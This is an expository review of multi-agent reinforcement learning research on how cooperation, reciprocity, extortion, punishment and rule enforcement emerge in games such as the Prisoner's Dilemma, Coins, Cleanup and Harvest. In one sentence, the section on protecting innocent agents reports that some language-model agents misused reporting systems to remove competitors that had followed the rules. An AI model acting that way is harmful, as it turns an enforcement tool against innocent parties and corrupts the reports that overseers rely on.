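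Independent learning also gives an agent little reason to learn to reciprocate cooperation. The main benefit of reciprocating is that the partner may learn to cooperate more, but an independent learner doesn't account for this because it treats its partner's policy as fixed.

Tit-for-tat is also a fragile equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that an agent facing tit-for-tat can always cooperate instead. It earns the same either way, so the payoffs give it no reason to stay ready to punish while its partner cooperates. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, although under the usual definition they are, because neither gains by switching.

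Lerer and Peysakhovich trained independent learners under conditions that favoured cooperation. Every game started as though both agents had just cooperated and had only a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. People often learn to cooperate in such games, but the agents did so reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs to make cooperating the better move.

### Looking one learning step ahead

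Foerster and colleagues' method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), makes each agent consider how the other is about to learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its return after the other agent's next update:

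V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises agent 2's return fastest, and η is the size of its step. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The agent then works out how this changes with θ₁. Foerster and colleagues hold the factor ∇₂V₁ fixed at this point, which leaves the update

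change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is agent 1's own step size. The first term is ordinary independent learning. The extra term multiplies two quantities: how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and how much agent 1 can alter the direction of that change by altering its own policy.

A simplified example shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q whatever happens, while agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 cooperates and b after it defects. Agent 2's incentive to raise q is 2γ(a − b) − 1, so agent 1 can strengthen it by raising a or lowering b. If all three probabilities are 0.5, γ is 0.96 and η is 1, agent 1's update before multiplying by δ is

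| | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| LOLA's extra term | +3.84 | −3.84 |
| Total | +3.36 | −4.32 |

The independent learner moves towards defecting in both cases. The LOLA agent moves towards tit-for-tat, because it benefits if agent 2 learns that cooperation gets a better response than defection. The result depends on how fast agent 1 expects agent 2 to learn. If η were below 0.125, the extra term would be too small to keep a from falling as well.

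In 50 training runs with exactly calculated returns, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and independent learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the returns from play, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and the independent learners still averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues also report that agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time with exact LOLA and 20.8 per cent with exact independent learning. The 20.8 per cent probably arises because an agent that always defects makes the same move as tit-for-tat in some situations. It can't mean that a fifth of the independent pairs cooperated, since their average would then have been about −1.8.

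A LOLA agent paired with an independent learner got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents got −1.04 each, so either agent would gain by adopting LOLA, whichever method the other used. An agent that assumed its partner used LOLA did slightly worse against a LOLA agent than an ordinary LOLA agent did.

In its basic form, LOLA requires an agent to know the other agent's policy parameters, its reward function and how it learns. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement in Coins, a game where a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, and the other player loses 2 if the coin was its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from each other's actions, they did so about 60 per cent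 of the time. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is also false whenever both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. As a result, LOLA agents can move away from stable points where learning should have converged.

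### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into the agent instead of relying on it to emerge. Because an agent has to learn how to cooperate in a game like Coins, their method first trains two pairs of policies. The cooperative pair learns to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, while each policy in the defecting pair learns to maximise only its own reward.

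The agent starts each game with its cooperative policy. Whenever its partner deviates from this policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, both with the partner's actual action and with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects until the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

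Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this deters defection under certain conditions. Ignoring errors in the learned policies, the main condition is that, from every state, the partner's loss when both players switch from cooperation to defection is greater than its largest possible gain from any single deviation divided by the discount factor.

They tested the method in Coins by matching it with partners that always cooperated or always defected. The partner's average scores show which behaviour each strategy encourages:

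| Agent's strategy | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | −56 | 2 |
| Defect for good after any deviation | −56 | 3 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 65 | 32 |

Only learned tit-for-tat made cooperating the better choice. Coins has many equally good ways to cooperate, and the unforgiving strategy in the third row failed because it treated any unexpected move as defection. Learned tit-for-tat reacts to how much the partner gained, so it can ignore harmless differences in how the partner plays.

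A new selfish learner learned to cooperate when paired with a fixed tit-for-tat agent, but learned to take every coin when paired with an agent that always cooperated or always defected.

Foerster and colleagues correctly object that the reciprocity in learned tit-for-tat comes from the designer and not from learning. But learned tit-for-tat can respond to a stranger within a single game, whereas LOLA can influence a partner only while that partner is learning. The designer must decide in advance what cooperation means, which is harder when there are several ways to divide the gains.

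### Extortion and cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for an agent to know the other agent's parameters or learning rule. Each training episode covers many successive games, and the agent's partner updates its policy between them. The agent remembers all these games and learns to maximise its total reward over them, so it can find out by trial and error how its behaviour changes what its partner learns.

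When its partners were independent learners, this agent learned extortion, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the benefit. Meulemans and colleagues used payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited, so cooperating again lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates gets an average of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 a round, and the extorter gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The partner would get nothing by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate despite the unequal split.

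Two extorters push each other towards cooperation. In the same example, each time one cooperates, it gives up 1 and can expect 1.2 back in the next round. Both therefore gain by cooperating more often, and as one does so, cooperating becomes more rewarding for the other. Meulemans and colleagues observed this shift towards cooperation when they trained agents first against independent learners and then against each other.

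Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate in a group that included independent learners from the start, although they exploited these short-sighted learners. Without independent learners in the group, the learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because none of them could watch another agent learn and so discover that reciprocity changes a partner's behaviour.

This account also explains why cooperation broke down when Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA agents look ahead over more of the other agent's learning steps, up to 20. After a few steps, the independent learner that the agent imagines still resembles its real partner, which is also trying to extort. After many steps, the imagined learner has changed so much that the agent's plan for extorting it no longer fits the real partner. When the researchers trained a new independent learner against one of these far-sighted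 agents, the learner gave in to the extortion, which shows that the agent had not simply learned to defect.

Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily freeze each other by firing. Their learning-aware agents got independent learners to do more of the cleaning. When paired with each other after training in a mixed group, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly and fired at each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. The researchers had to prepare the independent learners differently in this game because they would have learned too slowly from scratch. The CleanUp-lite results come from five runs.

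### Ordinary learners with varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) showed that agents can reach cooperation in the same way without LOLA's extra term or separate groups of fast and slow learners. The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of Meulemans and colleagues, with 100 rounds per episode. The agents were small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one round to the next and so can respond to the whole episode so far.

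Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed policy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent received no information about which kind of opponent it had, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and predictive policy improvement (PPI). They used A2C, a standard method, for independent learning. PPI trains a network to predict the whole sequence of moves and rewards. The agent then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and more often chooses the actions with better predicted results. Before the agent's first games, the network trained on 200,000 episodes between random fixed policies.

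Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents, with results averaged over ten runs. They ended up defecting in each of two controls:

- Agents played only against another learning agent, with no fixed policies.
- Agents still met both kinds of opponent, but learned at the start of each episode which kind they had, and received the exact probabilities if it was a fixed policy.

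The second control is especially informative because the agents faced the same opponents as in the main experiment but had more information about them. Because they knew the opponent in advance, they did not have to work out its policy during the episode, and cooperation disappeared. The first control is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced the games in its initial training with random moves. A2C had no such initial training, so its collapse is better evidence that the varied opponents mattered.

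Weis and colleagues then tested each part of their explanation separately. An agent trained only against random fixed policies learned to identify its opponent and find a good response within an episode. They froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen network could still adapt its moves during an episode, and the new agent learned to exploit that by extorting it. Finally, when they paired two agents that had learned extortion, the agents moved towards cooperation.

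Each learning agent thus had two roles that Meulemans and colleagues had given to different agents. It adapted quickly within an episode and could be extorted, while its network changed slowly across episodes and could learn to extort others.

The new A2C agent averaged a reward of about 1.25 against its frozen opponent, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation would have given it, while the PPI agent averaged about 0.9. Weis and colleagues suspect the A2C agent found a more complicated way to trick its particular opponent. When two A2C extorters met, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. The full mixture of opponents gave more reliable results than this last step on its own.

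Weis and colleagues suggest that large models trained on varied data could learn to cooperate in a similar way. Their evidence comes from small networks in a game with two moves, with an even split between learning agents and random policies. It doesn't show how much variety is enough, or whether the same pressures would produce cooperation when agents have to learn it as a long sequence of actions.

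### Choosing a partner

Letting agents choose their partners can also make ordinary learners cooperate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), Q-learning agents saw every other agent's last move and picked one agent as a partner for a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The chosen agent could not refuse. When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

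Agents that could choose their partners also began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes they had become better at finding partners that had just cooperated, and they exploited them. But cooperators were playing more often, which gave them more chances to earn rewards and to learn to punish exploiters. Exploitation fell steeply from about episode 5,000, and by about episode 15,000 most agents were playing something like tit-for-tat.

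An agent that punished a defector by defecting looked like a defector itself and attracted fewer partners. Agents that always cooperated often earned more, but they relied on others to punish defectors. When agents tried random moves more often, they began cooperating sooner but cooperated less in the end. With too few random moves, they had not learned to cooperate even after twice as many episodes.

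### Cooperation from one's own reward

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) returned to the idea of switching between a cooperative policy and a defecting one. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent needs to know its partner's rewards, whereas this one estimates them by imagining itself in its partner's place.

The agent learns a function Q(own action, other's action), which estimates its own return for each pair of actions in the current state. It also learns to predict how the other player will respond to each action it might take. It then judges its options by

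Q(own action, other's action) ± α × Q(predicted response, own action)

The second term swaps the players' positions, so the agent uses its own values to estimate what the other player gets. It adds this estimate when training its cooperative policy and subtracts it when training its defecting policy.

Suppose the agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and expects the other player to defect whatever the agent does. With α = 1, the cooperative version values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent cooperates even though it expects to get nothing. In training against a selfish PPO agent, the purely cooperative version averaged 0.7 a round and the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

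To avoid this, the agent in the full method keeps a running total of how much worse the other player's actions are for it than cooperative ones would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps and then tries cooperating again. With switching, the agent and the PPO learner earned a combined 5.99 a round out of a possible 6 while the agent was still learning its own policies. Two PPO agents earned a combined 2.

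The agent must observe the full state of the game, both players' actions and its own reward. It does not need the other player's reward or network parameters. Morri and colleagues say it does not need the other player's policy either, but their formula for training the agent's policy includes the other player's action probabilities, so an agent that cannot see them would have to estimate them. Changing places also works only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives, although their payoffs can differ in size.

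The method was less successful in CleanUp-Lite. The PPO learner cleaned more when its partner could switch to defecting, but that partner also tried to freeze it about twice as often as a purely cooperative partner did. The players' combined reward averaged 16 with switching, 18 without it, and 14 for two PPO agents. These differences are small relative to the variation between the five runs, but they suggest that punishment helps less when the players' main difficulty is dividing the work.

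### Information, group size and fairness

These methods differ in how much an agent has to know about the other player:

| Method | Information about the other player |
|---|---|
| LOLA | policy parameters (or an estimate from its actions), rewards and learning rule |
| Learned tit-for-tat | rewards, and actions during the game |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | actions over many games while it learns |
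| Training with varied partners | actions in the current episode |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | actions, and possibly an estimate of its policy |

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained the learning rule itself, adjusting how it updates policies until agents using it earned high returns over a lifetime of 100 matches. The finished rule uses only the agent's own payoff table and its record of play, including the other player's moves. It came first on average in a tournament against earlier methods. It also cooperated with copies of itself, but this is weaker evidence about selfish learners because Lee and colleagues credited each agent in those training matches with the average of both agents' returns.

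Most of this evidence comes from two-player games. Morri and colleagues chose them because it is clear who defected, and punishment affects only that player. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning a river to punish a free-rider also harms everyone who has been cooperating.

Some methods extend to more players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which can be added to PPO. The method makes an agent favour actions that help the others when its recent results have been better than expected, and actions that harm them when its results have been worse. This form of reciprocity still requires an estimate of how each action affects every other agent.

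A high total reward can also hide an unfair result. LOLA agents and those trained by Meulemans and colleagues both exploited independent learners. These learners sometimes earned more than they would have with another independent learner, as in the LOLA experiment, so whether the exploitation counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. An agent that earns a high reward and raises its partner's reward has not necessarily learned to cooperate fairly, and its behaviour towards a copy of itself is a poor guide to how it will treat a simpler learner.

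### Same rewards, opposite outcomes

None of the main results belongs under (a). Foerster and colleagues' independent learners learned to defect, while their LOLA agents learned to cooperate with the same payoffs and discount factor. Weis and colleagues' A2C agents went from cooperation to defection when the fixed policies were removed from their training, even though their rewards and learning algorithm stayed the same.

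The rules of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are not enough for a prediction of type (b) either, since mutual defection and reciprocal cooperation are both equilibria. Knowing how the agents learn, in addition to their objective and the rules, helps a great deal even without a full training run. A short calculation shows why independent learners that start at random will probably defect, while LOLA's extra term gives its agents a reason to reciprocate.

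Historically, LOLA's cooperation still belongs under (c). According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. The formula is also easy to over-read in hindsight. Looking further ahead led the agents to extort each other, although the formula would suggest that it should help.

Weis and colleagues did predict that varied partners would lead to cooperation, but they based this on what Meulemans and colleagues had learned from earlier training runs. Whether a particular pair of A2C extorters kept cooperating depended on the random seed, so that result also belongs under (c). The exploitation of Morri and colleagues' purely cooperative agent is a clearer case of (b), because the agent's formula gives weight to the other player's gains and a selfish partner has no incentive to reciprocate.

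## Punishment and pointless rules, 2020 to 2022

Agents in the commons game tagged rivals to get their apples, and envious agents in Harvest fined whoever was ahead, but neither group was enforcing a rule. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents with a similar beam can come to enforce a rule. Their agents learned to avoid a poisonous berry sooner when the group punished anyone who ate it, and sooner still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry. A fuller analysis, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, appeared in a journal in 2022.

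### Forbidden berries

Eight agents gather berries of 24 colours for 1,000 steps. Each berry gives 4 points, and berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them. One colour is poisonous. It also gives 4 points, but 100 steps later the poison takes effect, and each berry then gives the agent only 1 point.

Agents can fire a beam at one another. When a beam hits, the shooter normally loses 20 points and the target loses 35. When there is a rule, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a colour change that the other agents can see but it cannot. An agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

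Each population had 12 independent learners, eight of which played in any one episode. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions, with 15 populations in each of the two that had rules:

| | No rule | Useful rule | Useful rule and pointless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden berries | none | the poisonous one | the poisonous one and a harmless one |
| Time agents spent poisoned | did not fall | fell | fell faster and further |
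| Hits on marked agents | none possible | rose, then fell | rose higher, then fell |
| Group's total reward after early training | lowest | higher | highest for part of training |

Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, although it was in their interest. If an agent eats a berry every five steps, the poison reduces its reward by 0.6 points a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this amounts to a loss of about 22 points at the moment it eats the poisonous berry, far more than the 4 points it gains. But the agent eats about 20 other berries before the poison takes effect, so it can't easily tell which one was poisonous.

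Punishment makes this credit assignment easier because the penalty can arrive within a few steps. It can work even when it isn't certain, since an agent loses on average by eating a forbidden berry if its chance of getting hit is more than 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The agent can learn to avoid the berry without knowing anything about the poison. Köster and colleagues compare this to the tradition in parts of Latin America of cooking maize with ash, which helps to prevent the disease pellagra. People who follow the tradition often can't explain what it is for.

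### How a pointless rule helped

In both conditions with rules, agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, which only reduced their own score. They then became better at hitting marked ones. Later, they ate fewer forbidden berries and hit marked agents less often. Agents learned to comply last because they had little reason to avoid a forbidden berry until others could punish them reliably.

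Köster and colleagues explain the effect of the second ban as follows:

1. If all colours are equally common, an agent eating at random breaks one rule every 24 berries on average, but breaks one of two rules every 12. There are therefore more marked agents early in training.
2. The agents get more practice at recognising, chasing and hitting them. The skill is the same whichever berry the marked agent ate.
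3. Punishment becomes quicker and more certain, so agents can more easily connect it with the berry they have just eaten.
4. The agents learn to avoid each forbidden colour. They have to learn this separately for each one, but better enforcement helps with both.

Late in training, groups with two forbidden berry colours ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one.

Differences between populations partly support this account. With the useful rule alone, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

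Köster and colleagues also took agents from different stages of training and put each one in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with both rules were quicker to hit a marked agent, and they learned sooner to leave the poisonous berry alone. This shows that the agents had learned different responses and were not just reacting to a different group of agents around them. It does not isolate practice as the cause. Marking some agents at random early in training could do that, by providing extra practice without a second rule.

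The preprint also varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The pointless rule tended to help more when there were more players or when the poisonous berry was harder to identify, but neither pattern was consistent. The benefit was greatest with eight players, the number in the main experiment.

### The cost of extra punishment

Each hit on a marked agent lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, because the target loses 35 and the shooter gains 15. A hit on an unmarked agent lowers it by 55. Poison reduces the value of each berry by 3 points, so a correct punishment makes up for the 20-point loss if it prevents an agent from eating seven berries while poisoned. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry doesn't directly prevent poisoning, so it benefits the group only if it improves enforcement of the useful rule.

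For a while, this benefit was larger than the loss. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with both rules earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after they corrected for ten comparisons. The advantage in total reward then disappeared, although these groups still spent less time poisoned. They suggest that the continuing loss of reward from enforcing a useless rule may have cancelled the gain, or that agents avoided poison partly by moving more slowly.

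The pointless rule may also have made punishment more accurate. Some populations with only the useful rule went back to hitting many unmarked agents, but no population with both rules did.

### Learning what the group punishes

The berry game marks agents that have broken a rule so that others can identify them. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the rules emerge from the agents' own behaviour. Every agent could see a public record of each time one agent had another within range of its beam, and whether it fired. Each agent used this record to train a neural network classifier that predicted whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation. The agent earned a small extra reward for hitting another agent when its classifier predicted punishment, and lost twice that amount for hitting one when the classifier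 did not.

One test was Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the map it covers. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one, while every other berry gives 1. Agents therefore gain if they all plant the same colour, but they disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. The stakes are easy to calculate if agents share the berries equally and eat them as they grow:

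| Berries on the map | Growth, relative to an even mix | Average points per berry | Growth × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

On average over 20 runs, the agents with classifiers planted more than half the map in a single colour. They also earned more as a group than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties from punishment. But several runs settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If punishment early in training happened to favour blue, the classifiers learned that pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. An all-blue map is still better than an even mix, so a group can benefit from a poor rule and remain stuck with it.

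The other test was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where agents had to focus on removing one kind for apples to grow well. The agents with classifiers again did better than ordinary learners. The number of punishments stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents punished.

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the method in Cleanup. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, instead of stopping after an early phase, the group's return rose quickly and then declined, possibly because once agents stop free-riding, the record contains no new examples of free-riders being punished, and the classifiers stop predicting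 that the group disapproves of free-riding.

### Did the designers build enforcement in?

One objection to the berry experiment is that the agents punished rule-breakers because the designers rewarded them for it. A correct hit earned an agent almost as much as four healthy berries. Köster and colleagues concede that they supplied "an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, and that they have not shown how such a reward would arise.

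The payment removes what Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, call the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off but improves behaviour for everyone, so each agent would rather leave it to others. Societies have found ways to reward punishers. Punishers may gain a good reputation, which brings them better partners, or they may take the offender's property, as the law of medieval Iceland allowed. The transfer of 35 points from a marked agent to the shooter resembles the Icelandic arrangement.

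Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues tested how much rewarding punishment matters in *Altared Environments* (2024), using another version of Allelopathic Harvest. When agents neither gained nor lost points by punishing others with a beam, the 16 agents failed to agree on a colour. In a second condition, a hidden rule gave agents a net 10 points for hitting anyone who had last planted a colour other than red, and took away 10 points for hitting anyone who had last planted red. Halfway through an episode, more than 95 per cent of the berries were then one colour. The result was similar when a visible "altar" also displayed the approved colour, but fewer agents were free-riding.

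The objection correctly explains why the berry agents learned to punish, but not the effect of the pointless rule. The reward for a correct hit was the same with one ban as with two, and the second ban only gave agents more opportunities to earn it.

Vinitsky and colleagues' results suggest that the reward for punishing as the group does need not be large. In Allelopathic Harvest, it was only 0.2 points, compared with 1 or 2 for a berry. Even so, the designers supplied this motive, and they made offences easy to see by colouring each agent according to its most recent work.

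The berry game also protects innocent agents by deducting 20 points from any agent that hits an unmarked one. This penalty is possible only because the game always has an accurate record of who broke a rule, so other systems may lack this protection. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that some language-model agents misused simple reporting systems to remove competitors that had followed the rules.

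### Newcomers and unfamiliar rules

More recently, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn a group's existing rules. It placed a newcomer in a simulated community with one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as a ban on using a particular exit. The other agents followed scripts, and a red cross appeared on any agent that broke the rule. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule, and then had to complete tasks without breaking it.

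Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models tested, succeeded in 55.3 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent, but in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it. Two deep Q-networks succeeded in only 8.0 and 12.7 per cent, despite having a million steps to train on each rule.

The language models' beliefs about the rule improved most after the models broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. This limits what Vinitsky and colleagues' results imply about public punishment. Their agents benefited from the public record because each had a classifier trained on it, whereas a general-purpose model may make little use of the same information. Li and colleagues did not test whether newcomers would learn to enforce a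 rule, since the punishments came from the environment.

### What the rewards implied

Punishing in the berry game belongs under (a) because agents received points for hitting marked agents, much as they did for eating berries. Tagging in Gathering, by contrast, earned nothing by itself. Compliance belongs under (b) because an agent has a reason to avoid a harmless forbidden berry only if other agents will punish it for eating one.

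The effect of the pointless rule belongs under (c) because, judged by the payoffs alone, a second ban can only reduce rewards. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues point out that their result depends on enforcement and compliance being skills agents must learn. They predicted the benefit from this idea, but the same reasoning would have allowed the extra punishment to do more harm than good. The failure of agents without a rule also belongs under (c), because their incentives favoured avoiding the poison.

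In Allelopathic Harvest, the rules and the reward for conforming made agreement on a colour likely, but which colour won depended on chance events early in training. In an earlier version of the game, agents learned to keep replanting berries in new colours so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. The designers had not intended this and had to change the rules to stop it.

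## Separating conflicts of interest from failures of learning, 2025 and 2026

When no rule forbade it, agents in the berry game kept eating poison because they had not learned that each would earn more reward by avoiding it. Agents in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma have a conflict of interest, and they defect because they have correctly learned that defecting earns each of them more reward. New rewards or rules can resolve a conflict of interest, whereas better training may be enough when agents have overlooked something that would benefit each of them. Both problems lower the group's return, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

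### How much reward agents would have to share

One way to measure a conflict is to ask how much of their rewards agents would have to share before cooperating became the better choice for each of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, developed this idea for games with known payoffs. In reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

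R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

Each agent keeps all of its own reward when s = 1 and receives the group's average reward when s = 1/n, which removes any conflict between them. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperating is still better for every agent, whatever the others do.

The five-player coin game has a simple threshold. Contributing a coin costs the contributor 0.4 and gives each of the other four players 0.6. After the exchange, the contributor bears a share s of its loss and gets back (1 − s)/4 of each of the four gains:

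change = −0.4s + (1 − s)/4 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.6 − s

Contributing therefore benefits a player only when s < 0.6. If every player keeps half its reward, a contributor gains 0.1 instead of losing 0.4. All five then contribute and end with 3 coins each, because each player receives as much from the others as it gives away.

The agreement has to bind everyone, though. Suppose four players contribute their coins and exchange half their rewards, while the fifth keeps its coin and its whole reward but still receives transfers. The fifth player ends with 4.6 coins, 3.4 from the game and 1.2 from the others. Willis and colleagues leave open how agents would enforce such a contract.

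The same calculation gives a level for each of the two-player games described earlier:

| Game | Cooperating with a cooperator pays when | Cooperating with a defector pays when | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | s < 0.75 | s < 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chicken | s < 0.67 | always | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | always | s < 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Stag Hunt has a level below 1 even though two selfish players can cooperate stably. They need exchange only to remove the fear that their partner will defect. A low level therefore shows only that cooperation isn't yet the best reply to everything the others might do, not that selfish agents must fail.

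In the coin game, the level also depends on group size. If the bank still triples the pot but n players share it, contributing changes a player's exchanged reward by 3/n − s, so the level falls from 0.6 with five players to 0.3 with ten. Willis and colleagues found that in some games, adding players need not lower the level if agents can send different amounts to different recipients.

### Estimating the level by training

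No payoff formula gives the self-interest level of a gridworld game. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents in three Melting Pot games: seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and Externality Mushrooms with five agents.

Each agent had its own network and learned with PPO. Training had two parts:

1. The researchers began with one player and added others one at a time, with no reward exchange. The agents could thus learn how the environment worked before they had to deal with a full group.
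2. They then lowered s in nine steps and continued training the same agents, until each received an equal share of everybody's reward.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The test is demanding because the agents start out already settled into selfish behaviour. If they begin to cooperate at some value of s, the selfish outcome is probably no longer stable at that value.

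To choose the level, Willis and colleagues found the value of s with the highest average total reward. They then compared the average at each other value with this highest average, using Dunnett's test to correct for the multiple comparisons. Their estimate was the largest s whose average was not significantly lower, with a cutoff of p = 0.1.

### Harvest with one to seven agents

The first part of the training also served as an experiment on group size. A lone agent in Harvest earned the most. Groups of two, three and four sustained the apple supply in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed with five, six or seven agents. Every agent received a reward of 1 per apple throughout.

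Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to each agent bearing a smaller share of the loss from overharvesting in a larger group. If that were the only cause, the last-apple calculation from the commons game would put the group's loss from an emptied patch at between 4 and 5 apples, since the collapse began at five agents.

More agents on the same map also leave fewer apples for each of them, so crowding could produce the same pattern without any change in incentives. The second part of the experiment argues against crowding as the full explanation. Seven agents on the same map recovered once they shared enough of their rewards:

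| Share each agent kept | Total reward in Harvest (standard deviation) | Total reward in Cleanup (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | not listed |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | not listed | 4,313 (504) |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. At 0.29, an agent keeps 29 per cent of its reward and gives nearly 12 per cent to each of the other six agents.

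The change in Harvest is abrupt. At 0.33 the standard deviation is more than half the average, which suggests that only some runs had recovered. At 0.29 all five had. Cleanup improved more gradually, and its estimate depends on the cutoff. Its p-value at 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common cutoff of 0.05 would have given Cleanup the same range as Harvest. With only five runs, the test can also miss real differences, and each miss raises the estimated level.

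The levels describe what is needed to escape selfish behaviour, which is harder than avoiding it from the start. When Willis and colleagues trained groups directly from the single-agent policy, the agents also learned to cooperate at an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. They did not learn to cooperate without any exchange.

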